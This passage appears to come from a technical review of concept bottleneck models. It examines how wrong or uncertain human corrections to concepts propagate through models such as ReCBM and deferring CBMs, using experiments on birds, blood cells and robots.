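*ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives every concept an uncertainty between 0 and 1, which lets it distinguish a hesitant guess from a certain observation, as a single error rate cannot. The model learns which concepts occur together, imply one another or exclude one another, and passes evidence along these links. A concept with an uncertainty of 1 passes on nothing, and one that conflicts with its reliable neighbours passes on less, even if nobody has marked it as doubtful.

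Researchers tested the effect of wrong corrections by reversing a few concept values for images that the model had classified correctly, then counting how often the label changed to a particular wrong class. On CUB, reversing five of the 112 concepts changed the label to that class for 80% of the birds when the program marked the new values as certain, and for 30% when it marked them as fully uncertain. For white blood cells, which have 24 concepts, the figures were nearly 100% and 85%, so marking the values as uncertain gave little protection. These are close to worst cases, because the program picked concepts with strong links and a large effect on the label.

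Another experiment reversed half of the blood cell concepts and marked all of them as uncertain. The full model still got 76.0% of the labels right. Accuracy fell to 14.7% when the model didn't use the marks, and to 13.9% when it used the marks but not the links. The links therefore helped predict the label only when the model also used the uncertainty marks.

But in that experiment the marks revealed the right answers. For a concept that is either present or absent, anyone who knows that a value is wrong also knows the right one. A person who makes an honest mistake doesn't mark it. A more realistic test would have people mark the answers they are unsure of, some of which would be right.

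### People err on the hard questions

Park's flips are simpler than real mistakes because they are equally likely for every concept and independent of each other, and the model knows their exact rate.

People make more mistakes on concepts that are hard to see, and the uncertainty policy tends to select those concepts. If someone errs on 10% of concepts overall but on 30% of the hard ones, their first few answers may have an error rate near 30%, which is above the break-even point for the bird example. Even a model that allows for 10% errors would gain nothing from those answers on average.

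*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns from people's past answers when to defer to a person and when to use its own prediction. For one photograph of a sparrow, it deferred on five concepts, including features of the underparts, which were partly hidden by grass, and of the back, which was barely visible. Across the CUB dataset, with human answers simulated from the original annotators' recorded uncertainty, deferring on concepts gave no advantage. The model treats concepts as independent, so a mistake in one answer could not spread to other concepts. But its estimates of when a person is likely to be right could replace the single error rate in the latent class update.

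The robot experiments show how much it matters which concepts the errors are about. The simulated expert and a language model both answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's answers gave a standard CBM 42% of the improvement that perfect answers would have given, while the language model's gave only 11%. The language model was right about the robots' knees only half the time, and knees were the concept that most often needed correcting. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two sets of answers about knees, the results swapped too.

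Of the four concept-based designs in that benchmark, only the energy-based CBM is built to propagate corrections. After up to three corrections per robot, using the expert's answers instead of perfect ones lowered its score by 4.0 points and the standard CBM's by 5.2. This doesn't show that propagation is safe, because the robots come in every combination of body parts, so there is little real dependence through which a mistake could spread. The energy-based model also switches from image to concepts after a correction, which affects its results.

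A person's mistakes can also be correlated. Evening light that makes a bird's grey breast look yellow will also make its belly look yellow. With a 20% error rate and two equally likely classes with very sharp profiles, two matching answers raise the probability of the class they favour to 0.94 if the errors are independent. If the same light caused both answers, the second adds no information and the probability should stay at 0.80. Checking a correction against the other answers fails here because the wrong answers agree.

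Estimating the person's error rate has a similar problem. A program could ask about concepts that the model is almost certain of and count how often the person disagrees, but those are mostly the easy ones, so the estimate would be too low for the questions that matter. Separate rates for each concept would help, but measuring them would require people to answer questions about images whose true concepts are already known.
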